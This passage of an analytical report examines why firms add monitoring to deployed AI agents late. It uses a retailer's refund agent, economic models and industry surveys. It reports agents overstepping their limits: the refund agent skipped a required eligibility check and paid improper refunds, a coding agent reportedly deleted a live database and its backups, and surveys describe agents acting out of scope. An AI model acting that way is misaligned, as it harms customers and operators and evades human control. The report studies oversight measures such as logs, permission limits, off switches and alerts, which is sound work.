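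If all the agent's tool calls pass through one piece of code, an engineer can add logging there in a few lines, and the job is much the same in July as in March. The retailer's eligibility alert was similar, since it only had to read existing logs. For work like this, k is close to 1, and it could fall below 1 if coding tools keep getting cheaper. But if each tool connects to the agent separately, the engineer must find and change every connection. Routing all the calls through a single point before launch therefore takes little work and keeps monitoring easy to add later. It also follows Boehm and Basili's advice about confining changes to small modules.

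Permissions are harder to change once other work relies on them. In January, only the prototype used the retailer's refund tool, so making the tool reject unchecked orders would have meant changing one program. Suppose that by the following year the call centre and the returns desk also use it, and both expect it to pay every refund they request. The same change now means altering and retesting three systems, and perhaps retraining staff. An agent with a single password for every company database creates the same problem on a larger scale. Changing permissions is the part of the work that most resembles Boehm's steep curve.

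Missing records are worse still, because a deployer often can't recreate them. If the retailer had not saved its agent's tool calls, it couldn't have worked out which refunds had skipped the check that spring. A deployer that postpones everything else should still save tool calls from the first day, although storing customers' data costs money and the deployer has to protect it.

### The harm done before the repair

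The delayed issue effect concerns only the effort of repair. A fault in a live product also does harm until somebody stops it:

total cost of a fault = cost of repair + (harm per day × days until someone stops it)

Suppose the retailer's agent issued six improper refunds a day, averaging $100 each. Over 59 days that comes to $35,400. The repair took an afternoon and would have taken as long on the first day, so the retailer's k for this fault was about 1. An alert that led someone to stop the agent within a day would still have saved nearly $35,000.

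Arguments about the cost of delay often mix the harm a defect causes with the price of fixing it late. McConnell supports the rule that late fixes cost more with two American space missions that failed in 1999, where undetected software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody could repair the software in the field, so that money measures the harm rather than the price of a late fix. Boehm and Basili separate the two. For an ordinary commercial billing system, they assume that lost sales, wasted staff time, extra customer service, lawsuits and other effects of defects cost about as much as developing and maintaining the software over its lifetime.

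Early monitoring can therefore be worth its price even if Menzies and colleagues are right about repair costs. A firm feels the loss from waiting more strongly when the money is its own, as it was for the retailer. If the agent had instead wrongly refused six valid refunds a day, the repair would have been just as quick, but customers would have borne the $35,400 loss.

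## The view that others bear the cost of waiting

Economists would call the loss from a wrongly refused refund an externality, a cost of one party's decision that someone else pays. A firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing losses to others, and it loses little by spending late. On this view, a manager who fully understands the risks may still postpone monitoring.

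In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates the point with fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, but used the money more effectively. The comparison is suggestive at best, since so few countries can differ in many other ways.

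A customer whom the retailer's agent wrongly refuses is in much the same position as the British bank customer. The customer sees one polite message, while the retailer holds the records that would show a pattern. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily pay $100 to protect their own machines but not even $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon. The retailer behaved like this in July. Its new alert checks for refunds the agent should not have paid, but nobody built one for refunds it wrongly refused, although both alerts could use the same logs.

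### The race to be first

Anderson also argues that sellers delay security because they are rushing to win the market. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, cost a lot to develop but little to copy, and are hard to switch away from. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant seller, so arriving early is worth a great deal. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in these conditions. Security can also deter the outside programmers whose applications make a platform attractive, because it makes their work harder. A seller therefore does better to add security after winning the market.

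This fits a company selling a platform for AI agents better than it fits the retailer, whose shoppers gain nothing from each other's use of the refund agent. It also differs from an externality, because making firms pay for the harm they cause would not remove this reason to hurry. In the startup example, a firm that bore the whole loss from an incident would pay $127,000 on average if it waited and $60,000 if it built monitoring now. If building monitoring first delayed the launch, and the delay cost the firm more than $67,000 in lost business, it would still launch without monitoring.

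### Why buyers don't pay for safety they cannot see

A company that buys an AI agent from a vendor will suffer some of the harm if the agent is bad, so it should be willing to pay for good monitoring. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why such a buyer may not get what it would pay for. In Anderson's version, 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

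Much the same can happen with monitoring. Suppose a buyer values an agent at $100,000 a year with good monitoring and $80,000 without it, and the monitoring costs the vendor $15,000. Half the vendors provide it, but buyers can't tell which, so they pay either kind $90,000. A vendor that drops its monitoring still gets $90,000 and saves $15,000. As others follow, the price falls to $80,000 and monitored agents disappear from the market, even though buyers valued the monitoring at $5,000 more than it cost.

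A buyer can see in a demonstration how well an agent answers, but not who reads its alerts at night. The law firm Jones Walker warns that a company's worst weaknesses may come from vendors whose security practices it cannot fully audit. Anderson describes how independent evaluation, the obvious remedy, went wrong in computer security. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it meant to use itself, but under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products and could choose the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found none of the results satisfactory.

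Akerlof's argument is weaker for large buyers, which can demand to see logs or run their own tests during a trial. It doesn't apply to the retailer's shoppers, because they never chose the agent and pay nothing for it. Giving buyers better information wouldn't reduce the risk to those shoppers.

### What a firm should spend on its own losses

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on security if it wants to minimise its own costs. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without any extra security, and L the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. Spending z reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The net benefit is

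[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should stop when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that this point always comes before spending reaches 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. It often comes much earlier. One simple member of the first family is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. Setting the marginal benefit equal to one dollar gives

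z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

which is never more than 25% of vL. If αvL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

The loss in this model is the loss to the firm. Applying it to a deployer means replacing L with bL, where b is defined as in the timing rule, and treating a fault in the agent like a successful attack. The table uses figures from one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, an expected loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001, and varies only b.

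| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Best spending for the firm | Expected loss remaining, to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | about $41,000 | about $283,000 |
| 25% or less | nothing | $400,000 |

Halving the firm's share of the loss cuts its spending by more than half. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss spends nothing, even though $100,000 of spending would prevent $200,000 of harm.

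The 37% ceiling has conditions that many deployers won't meet. The firm must care only about its average loss, and no single loss can be catastrophic. It must also already have some security staff and tools, so that extra protection has no fixed cost. A company launching its first agent often lacks these, and Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost makes spending nothing the best choice. They left open whether the ceiling holds for other forms of S, and for some it does not. The ceiling also doesn't apply to monitoring sold as a single $60,000 package, as in the timing rule. The model covers only one period, in which every decision and outcome happens at once, so it can show how much to spend but not when.

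### How large a share would make a firm act

The timing rule does address when the firm builds the controls. In the startup example, waiting costs $27,000 plus b times the $100,000 expected loss from an incident. That total equals the $60,000 price of building now when b is 0.33, so the firm waits at the original b of 0.1 and builds immediately if b is 1.

At b = 0.1, waiting saves the firm $23,000 and leaves customers and other outsiders with an expected loss of $90,000. To change the firm's decision, fines or court awards would have to add at least $23,000 to its expected cost. Since the chance of an incident is 2%, the penalty would have to be at least $1.15 million if every incident led to one, or $11.5 million, more than twice the harm done, if only one in ten did.

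Many startups couldn't pay either sum. A company with assets of $1 million can lose no more than that, so its share of a $5 million loss is at most 0.2, regardless of the law. It will wait to add safety controls unless something else, such as compulsory insurance, makes it act.

An agent usually depends on several firms, and each may leave the monitoring to the others. Suppose that the model developer, the deployer and the vendor of the refund tool would each bear a fifth of the loss, and that any of them could build the monitoring for $60,000. Waiting costs each firm $47,000, which is less than building the monitoring alone, so all three wait. Together they would bear three-fifths of the loss, and waiting would cost them $87,000. They would therefore gain by splitting the $60,000, but one of them has to propose it and they have to agree on how to divide the work.

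Some controls are worth building before release even when b is low. The $5,000 alert on the most dangerous action prevents half the expected loss, so building it before release is worthwhile for any firm that bears more than 5.5% of the loss. Once the alert is in place, building the rest early is worthwhile only if the firm bears more than about 61%. Externalities can therefore explain thin monitoring at a startup's launch much better than they can explain a complete lack of it.

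### What security breaches cost the firm

Nobody has measured b for AI deployers. The closest evidence comes from event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from its earlier behaviour. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined news of incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022. Shares fell by about 0.89% on average. This fall was highly significant by the usual test, which assumes that companies' share prices move independently and that incidents don't make them more volatile. After correcting for both assumptions, the researchers could not distinguish the average fall from zero.

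Incidents in which data leaked were an exception, with an average fall of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Health-sector companies lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, had no detectable effect. These results fit poorly with the view that firms escape the cost of harming others, since a leak exposes other people's data while ransomware mostly stops the company's own work.

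Sales can suffer too. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending and others, which found that banks lost deposits after breaches and other companies lost a large amount of sales. Shares were still doing 3.5% worse than expected after a year. But they also cite Romanosky's 2016 analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, which found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year. For most firms, a breach is therefore a manageable expense, and modest spending on prevention may be rational.

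*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, points out that event studies cover only listed companies and announced breaches, and that they measure the cost investors expect rather than the actual cost. They also leave out what the victims lost. A $1.9 billion fall could be a small part of the total harm or more than the victims lost, so it can't be turned into a value of b.

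### What AI failures cost the firm

Research on AI incidents is newer, and there is less of it. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. That order roughly fits the externality view, because a paying customer notices a wrong answer, while someone rejected by a biased system may never learn of the bias. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average fall of 21%, but it covers only five companies, so one disaster could account for much of the fall.

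Investors do not seem to treat all AI risks alike. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 newspaper articles to track different kinds of AI risk and found that exposure to some kinds, but not all, affected share returns.

The largest body of evidence concerns what companies tell investors. American listed companies must describe in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm to outsiders belongs there only if it could cost the company money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the company mentioned that type of risk in its filings before or after the event. Companies did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent news media.

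Deployers warned investors less often than developers did. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in their filings beforehand in 24% of incidents where they had only deployed the system, compared with 58% where they had supplied it to others. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may cover AI under general warnings about defective products. They also caution that they observed disclosures, not costs, so a company that left out a risk may have expected no loss, or may have expected one and not disclosed it. At a company as large as Amazon, which had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents, a single failure may be too small to interest investors even if it seriously harms someone.

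### Reputation, and losses that fall on the firm itself

Defenders of the market reply that firms bear more of the harm than these calculations assume, because customers leave and business clients can claim under their contracts. Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* reports that 38% of S&P 500 companies mention reputational damage as a risk of AI, more than mention any other kind of risk. If reputational damage raises b from 0.1 to above 0.33, the startup in the example should build its monitoring before launch.

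Harm damages a company's reputation only if somebody notices it and traces it to the company. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. Six shoppers a day who are wrongly refused have no way of finding one another. Monitoring would reveal the pattern, but it would also create records that those shoppers could use against the retailer, which gives a cynical firm another reason to wait.

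A stronger objection is that firms also monitor late when their own money is at risk. The retailer lost the money its agent paid out in improper refunds, so b was 1 for that fault, and the alert was still late. The AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted DataTalks.Club's live database and its backup snapshots. The operator had a strong financial reason to prevent this.

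Part of the answer may be that managers do not always bear their firm's losses. Anderson notes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from famous suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it. If the retailer judges its product team by launch dates and customer satisfaction, while improper refunds come out of another department's budget, the team's b is close to zero even though the company's is 1. Gordon and Loeb leave such conflicts out of their model. But divided budgets cannot explain why controls are added late in a small business whose owner runs the agent and pays for its mistakes.

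## The view that monitoring is hard to specify and has no owner

A small business owner who runs an AI agent and bears the consequences of its mistakes has good reason to monitor it, but may start late because it isn't obvious what to watch for. In a larger company, someone may know what to watch for but lack the time or authority to act on it.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) give an early account of these difficulties in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, six each from small, medium-sized and large companies, whose products ranged from self-driving cars to online advertising. Few of the engineers worked with language models, but their complaints apply surprisingly well to the refund agent.

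### Correct answers that arrive late or never

To count a model's mistakes, a team needs to know the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. An engineer at a small finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback came at least two weeks late, if it came at all, so the team had no idea how well its models did on live data. Another small company spent two to three years on a system for people to label live data by hand.

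The retailer discovers some improper refunds a few weeks later, when the returned parcels arrive. But if the agent refuses a valid request, the customer may keep the item, in which case no parcel arrives and the retailer doesn't learn of the mistake.

Teams therefore rely on indirect signs, such as drift, a change in the data a model receives or in the predictions it makes. Measuring these changes would not have helped the retailer in April, when the policy change altered the right answers but not the customers' messages or the agent's decisions. Engineers call a change in the right answers concept drift. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and found only two in which concept drift was monitored.

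### Faults that nobody thought to list

A team can write a specific alert only for a fault it has anticipated, and most of the bugs engineers described to Shankar and colleagues were one-offs. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text. At another company, half the values in one of a model's inputs were missing for a long time. A third engineer recalled a change to the training code that had two variables swapped. The model's accuracy was high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code.

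Teams add to their lists of faults as they gain experience. At a financial technology company, engineers tested a customer-support chatbot by pretending to be abusive customers, then watched its suggested replies during the early stages of release. They added a filter for each new kind of bad reply. One filter blocked any reply containing a time of day, because the model would guess when the business opened.

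Language models make monitoring harder to specify. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It reports that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can write almost anything and it is unclear which groups its answers affect.

Developers may also look mainly for the kinds of failure they already know. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), developers consistently took "AI safety" to mean preventing particular engineering failures, such as invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. This definition is concrete enough to work with, but it could easily leave out cases where shoppers give up on valid claims, because nothing in the software has visibly failed.

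### Alerts that need live traffic

Many alerts go off when a number crosses a threshold. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knew where to set the thresholds, and that this was the hard part rather than the software.

Suppose the retailer wants to know if its agent starts refusing valid requests. An obvious alert would go off when the agent refuses an unusually large share of them. The January tests can't show what share is usual, because every test order was eligible. Say that after full release the agent receives 600 requests a day and normally refuses 40% of them. By chance alone, the daily share will vary with a standard deviation of

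√(0.4 × 0.6 / 600) = 0.02

or two percentage points. If the agent now begins to refuse six valid requests a day, the share rises by one point, to 41%. An alert set at 41% would go off on about three in ten ordinary days. An alert set at 44% would go off by mistake about once in six weeks, and about once in two weeks if the fault were present, so a single alert would tell the retailer little. To be confident that the share had risen by one point, the retailer would have to compare about eight weeks of normal traffic with eight weeks of traffic after the fault began, and nothing else could change in the meantime. Nobody could have set this alert on 2 March.

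Guessing also has drawbacks. An engineer who worked on recommender systems said the team typically ignored most alerts, and that about 90% needed no immediate action. Another said new colleagues panicked during their first two turns on call, so the company had them shadow someone until they learned which patterns mattered.

### What practitioners find hardest

Other problems are reported more often than these technical obstacles. Naveed and colleagues counted the challenges reported in their 94 sources and found that 31 mentioned difficulty locating the root cause of a fault, and 30 mentioned organisational and skill gaps. Missing ground truth and poorly set alerts were mentioned in 15 each. The counts don't measure how serious each problem is. Many of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, whose makers have an interest in describing problems their products solve.

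Finding a root cause is hard because a fault can start in many places. An improper refund might come from the nightly copy of delivery dates, the policy text, the agent's instructions, the model or the refund tool, and each may belong to a different team. None of the 94 sources covers every part of a live system. This difficulty delays the repair more than it delays the first alert, but a team that expects every alert to require a day of searching has less reason to want alerts.

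Tool makers have paid more attention to drift than to organisational and skill gaps. Nine sources in the review report difficulty in measuring drift, and 18 offer ways to deal with it. Thirty report organisational and skill gaps, but only 10 offer ways to deal with them. Those 10 mostly suggest simpler dashboards, documentation and process guides, which don't settle who is responsible for monitoring.

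An earlier survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), questioned 91 practitioners and asked those who already monitored a system what made it difficult. Added work and cost, including fatigue from false alarms, made up 40% of the challenges they described. Another 31% concerned setting up the monitors, such as choosing what to measure and where to put thresholds, and 21% concerned connecting tools to existing systems. One respondent complained that there were no monitoring tools that could simply be plugged into small systems. The most popular request for better tools was automatic setup.

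Only about 31 participants (34%) answered the question about challenges. More than three-quarters of the whole sample lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. The question also missed anyone who had found the obstacles too great to begin. Poor or missing data, including missing ground truth, made up only 8% of the challenges. This counts against late ground truth being the main obstacle, but with so few respondents, the 8% represents only a handful of comments.

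### Who gets rewarded for release, and who for safety

Several people at the retailer monitored some part of the agent that spring. But the managers who shortened the return window had no particular reason to think about software, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the agent still followed the written procedure.

Research on this problem comes mainly from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who try to make their companies' AI systems fair, transparent and safe. Their work is broader than monitoring, but it competes with product launches for the same money and engineers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 of them at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. One said that people who raised concerns about unfair algorithms faced the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven of the 26 did the work in addition to their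 official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Companies most often judged them on work that brought in revenue, and many volunteers struggled to explain their responsible-AI work in performance reviews. In several cases the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

Later interviews show more clearly who made the decisions. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them in responsible-AI roles at large technology and consulting firms. Product managers controlled the time and resources, and company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product teams were mostly friendly but often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were likely to delay the launch. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked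 whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give a clear answer. Here the lack of a specification and the lack of an owner made each other worse, because somebody needed the authority to choose an acceptable score.

A firm may refuse to pay for monitoring until it sees evidence of harm that only monitoring could provide. Two of the interviews illustrate this problem. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the platform caused harm and that ignoring the harm would cost more than slowing the product down, but the company's data systems could not easily supply that proof. A director at another company had never felt the need to consult its fairness team, because fairness problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

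Conditions have since improved. Deng and colleagues found that studies published from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs and more routine testing. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation for continuous evaluation, and some teams keep databases of failures that users report. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. That total covers studies from 2019 to 2025, so it can't show how much the problem has eased. Most of the evidence also comes from interviews, and people who do this work may be especially likely to feel their employers undervalue it.

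A formal requirement does not necessarily make anyone responsible for meeting it. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise.

Monitoring seems more likely to have an owner where companies treat AI as part of ordinary operations. Six of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed described a rota that made one engineer at a time responsible for each model. Four of the six worked at large companies, one at a medium-sized company and one at a small one. The study included only six interviewees from each size of company, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with the idea that a company needs a certain number of engineers before it can assign one to monitoring. Responsibility can still lapse when staff leave. Five engineers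 said that turnover made data checks hard to maintain because successors could not easily interpret limits that a departed colleague had set.

### What can be ready on the first day

People who favour early safety work can accept most of this and still object to launching without controls. In their survey, Naveed and colleagues advise teams to decide early in development what they need to monitor and to leave places in the software where tools can attach. Teams can set up logs, permission limits, an off switch and a named owner without knowing how customers will behave. The table shows how this reply applies to the retailer.

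| Control | What the retailer needs first | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every tool call | A little code | 2 March |
| Refund tool that rejects unchecked orders | The written procedure | 2 March |
| Off switch, with staff ready to handle refunds | A manager's decision | 2 March |
| Alert when a refund skips the eligibility check | The written procedure and the logs | 2 March |
| Daily reading of 20 full records | An employee who knows the policy | 2 March |
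| Comparison of refunds with returned parcels | The first parcels | Late March |
| Alert for an unusual share of refusals | About eight weeks of full traffic | Late May |
| Alert for a fault that nobody has imagined | A first sight of the fault | After it happens |

The eligibility alert avoids all three technical obstacles. The log shows whether the agent made the check, so nobody has to wait for a parcel. The procedure is a short list of required steps, so the team doesn't need to anticipate every possible error. No refund should be issued without a check, so the team can set the threshold at zero without live data. The lack of an owner could therefore explain the retailer's entire 126-day adoption lag, since technical difficulty explains none of it.

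Reading records by hand also needs no threshold, and it can reveal faults that nobody expected. One small company in Shankar and colleagues' study hired freelancers to label about 20 items a day. If a retail employee did the same, at three minutes per record, it would take an hour a day. If six of each day's 600 requests ended in an improper refund, the employee would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.99²⁸⁰) of finding at least one in two weeks. The employee would have to read the tool calls and order dates as well as the replies.

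Releasing a product in stages helps with the alerts that do need live data. Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing new models to a small group before larger ones. The retailer did this too. Its pilot would have produced about 900 requests in March, enough to estimate the normal share of refusals to within about three percentage points, but nobody used them for that.

An off switch is only useful if something can take over when somebody presses it. Five engineers kept an older or simpler model to fall back on, and one accepted that the fallback would make less money. The retailer would need enough employees to handle refunds themselves for a day or two. That is easy with 30 requests a day and much harder with 600, so the retailer should arrange cover before full release.

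A named owner is the easiest control for a firm to have only on paper. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a safety culture grows out of relations within an organisation and that installing its elements doesn't have a predictable effect on risk. An owner who reports to the person responsible for the launch date may hesitate to press the switch. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. In their review, Naveed and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that firms decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, and who may change it or approve a response. A firm can settle all of that before launch, but it is harder to ensure in advance that the owner will have the time and support to do the job.

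### Weak evidence as a reason to wait

A manager may also doubt that monitoring works. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present an approach or a tool. Forty-five of these offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites. One vendor reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster. Such figures don't measure how many real faults a tool finds or misses.

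Such doubts can change the answer that the timing rule gives. In the startup example, waiting to build the $5,000 alert costs $2,250 on average in later work and $5,000 in expected losses. If q is the manager's estimate of the chance that the alert works, building it now is cheaper only if

$2,250 + q × $5,000 > $5,000

which means that q must be above 55%. A manager who has read only vendors' websites might reasonably put it lower.

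Firms can still run their own evaluations despite the lack of published ones. Naveed and colleagues suggest testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately planted faults before putting them into service, much as Mohammadi did with the 400 recorded runs. For a simple alert, this might take an afternoon. The retailer would not have needed to plant a fault, because its prototype was already skipping the eligibility check in January. An alert connected to those test runs would have gone off before the agent served any customers.

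## How soon AI deployers add monitoring today

The retailer began monitoring its agent 126 days after the first live use. Nobody knows how typical that is, because surveys record which controls companies have now, not when they added them. In late 2025, one survey found that 89% of organisations could observe their AI agents, while another found that only 8% had fully set up observability for their generative-AI applications. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

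### The position in 2022

*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski et al., 2024) provides a baseline from before the release of ChatGPT. Its survey collected 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022. One question was what percentage of the machine-learning projects that reached production had their models monitored. Of the 160 people who answered it, 33% gave a figure below 20%, and only 19% gave one of 80% or more.

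The paper groups the answers into bands, so the average is somewhere between 32% and 52%. Using the midpoint of each band gives about 42%. This is an average over people, so someone who has seen two models counts as much as someone who has seen two hundred. The paper gives the 33% a margin of error of a quarter of a percentage point, but with 160 respondents it should be about seven points. The published margin seems to describe the average of the 1,000 artificial samples that the researchers drew from their data, which becomes more exact as they draw more samples. The respondents came from partner companies and social media, and many were in Brazil.

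When these practitioners monitored a model, 63% watched its inputs and outputs and only 13% watched its fairness. That fits the view that firms neglect harm to outsiders, although fairness is also harder to measure. Only about 30% rated monitoring as difficult, compared with almost 50% for putting a model into production. This is some evidence against difficulty as the main cause of delay, unless many respondents had never tried monitoring. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same survey that more than 30% of projects used no management framework, which could easily leave no one responsible for monitoring.

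### Seven recent surveys

Companies that sell monitoring or security products paid for most of the recent surveys. LangChain, which makes software for building agents and sells a product for tracing and evaluating them, ran a public questionnaire for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Elastic, an observability company, sponsored Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025). *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) summarises a survey of large organisations by Monte Carlo, which sells tools for observing data and agents. A fourth survey, reported in *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), comes from Salt Security, which protects the connections between software systems.

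Three more surveys appeared in the autumn of 2026. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a study by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security company Cequence. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) and *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) both cover a survey from Splunk, Cisco's observability business. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the third survey, the largest of the seven. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) names no sponsor for it but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

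| Survey | Who answered | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 volunteers, 49% at firms with fewer than 100 people | 18 November to 2 December 2025 | Whether they have "some form of observability" for their agents, and how they evaluate them | 89% have observability, 52% evaluate on test sets, 37% evaluate live |
| Dimensional Research, for Elastic | 526 managers who choose or fund observability tools, at firms with more than 500 employees | 2025 | "Has your organization enabled LLM observability for internal Generative AI apps?" | 8% fully, 36% in process, 41% planning to |
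| Monte Carlo, in Sekuj | 260 engineers, architects and leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Published April 2026 | Whether the organisation deployed agents faster than teams felt fully prepared to support | 64% yes |
| EMA for Cequence, in Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Reported 1 September 2026 | Whether they can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, using automated mechanisms | 32% yes |
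| Salt Security | More than 380 technology and security professionals | Published 13 October 2026 | Whether they can trace every agent's full path, and stop an agent automatically | 12.5% and 17.5% |
| Splunk, in Palmer | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries | Published 20 October 2026 | Whether they can effectively monitor for hallucinations (answers that an AI invents) | 58% yes |
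| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Reported 6 November 2026 | Whether the organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% yes |

Dimensional Research publishes the exact question and every answer option. For the other surveys, the table gives the closest published wording. The Vanson Bourne result measures what managers want, so it doesn't show how many companies have monitoring, because a company with good controls might still want better ones.

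### How 89% and 8% can both be right

The two surveys set very different standards. A developer who saves an agent's replies to a file could truthfully tell LangChain that the agent has some form of observability. Elastic's 8% included only companies that were "fully enabled". Another 36% had started the work, for a total of 44%, or 47% of the companies that had such applications. In LangChain's survey, 62% had detailed tracing, which lets staff inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Comparing that 62% with Elastic's 47% narrows the gap between the surveys from 81 points to 15.

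The respondents were also describing different things. LangChain asked about the respondents' agents, which at a small firm may mean a single product. Elastic asked about a company's internal applications as a group, so a bank that had covered 19 of its 20 applications might not call itself fully enabled. Dimensional Research used "internal" to mean applications that a company had developed itself, but some managers may have thought only of tools for their own staff and left out agents that serve customers.

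Most of LangChain's respondents worked in technology companies, and because LangChain makes agent software, the people who answer its survey are likely to be keen builders of agents. Elastic's respondents managed observability tools for their whole company, so they may not know when a product team has set up its own tracing.

LangChain's closest figure for monitoring, in the sense of analysing live behaviour and responding to it, is the share of respondents who evaluate live outputs. That share was 37% overall and 45% among those with agents in production. The two headline figures don't measure monitoring in this sense, and neither does the 52% for evaluation, which refers to scoring on fixed test cases, often before release.

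Several surveys have asked whether a company can find out what an agent did, and small changes in wording make a large difference to the results. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports one such figure. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports another, from a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders for the data-security company Rubrik.

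| What the company can do | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls | 62% | LangChain |
| Easily produce a complete record of one agent's past 30 days | about 54% | EMA, in Mascellino |
| Audit every agent action | 49% | Zorz |
| Easily trace a failure from end to end | 47% of engineers and architects | Monte Carlo, in Sekuj |
| See fully which agents are operating | 23% | Rubrik, in Security MEA |
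| Reconstruct within minutes everything an agent did yesterday | 15.7% | Salt Security |
| Trace the full path consistently, across all agents | 12.5% | Salt Security |

The share answering yes mostly falls as the questions get stricter. The retailer could have answered yes to the first question and no to the last two, depending on how long its engineers needed to search the logs. The figures come from different samples, so wording can't explain all of the differences. But a reader who sees only "12.5% can trace their agents" would get a much worse impression than one who sees only "62% have detailed tracing".

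### How sponsors and respondents bias the results

Companies that sell monitoring benefit from surveys showing that others lack it. Salt Security's summary states that 50% of organisations have had an AI do something they did not authorise. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) points out that the actual figure was 49.8% and included people who only suspected this had happened. It also cautions that the results don't represent all organisations that use agents. According to Gibson's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026), Cisco similarly presented Splunk's results as evidence that the urge to deploy agents is outpacing the ability to monitor them.

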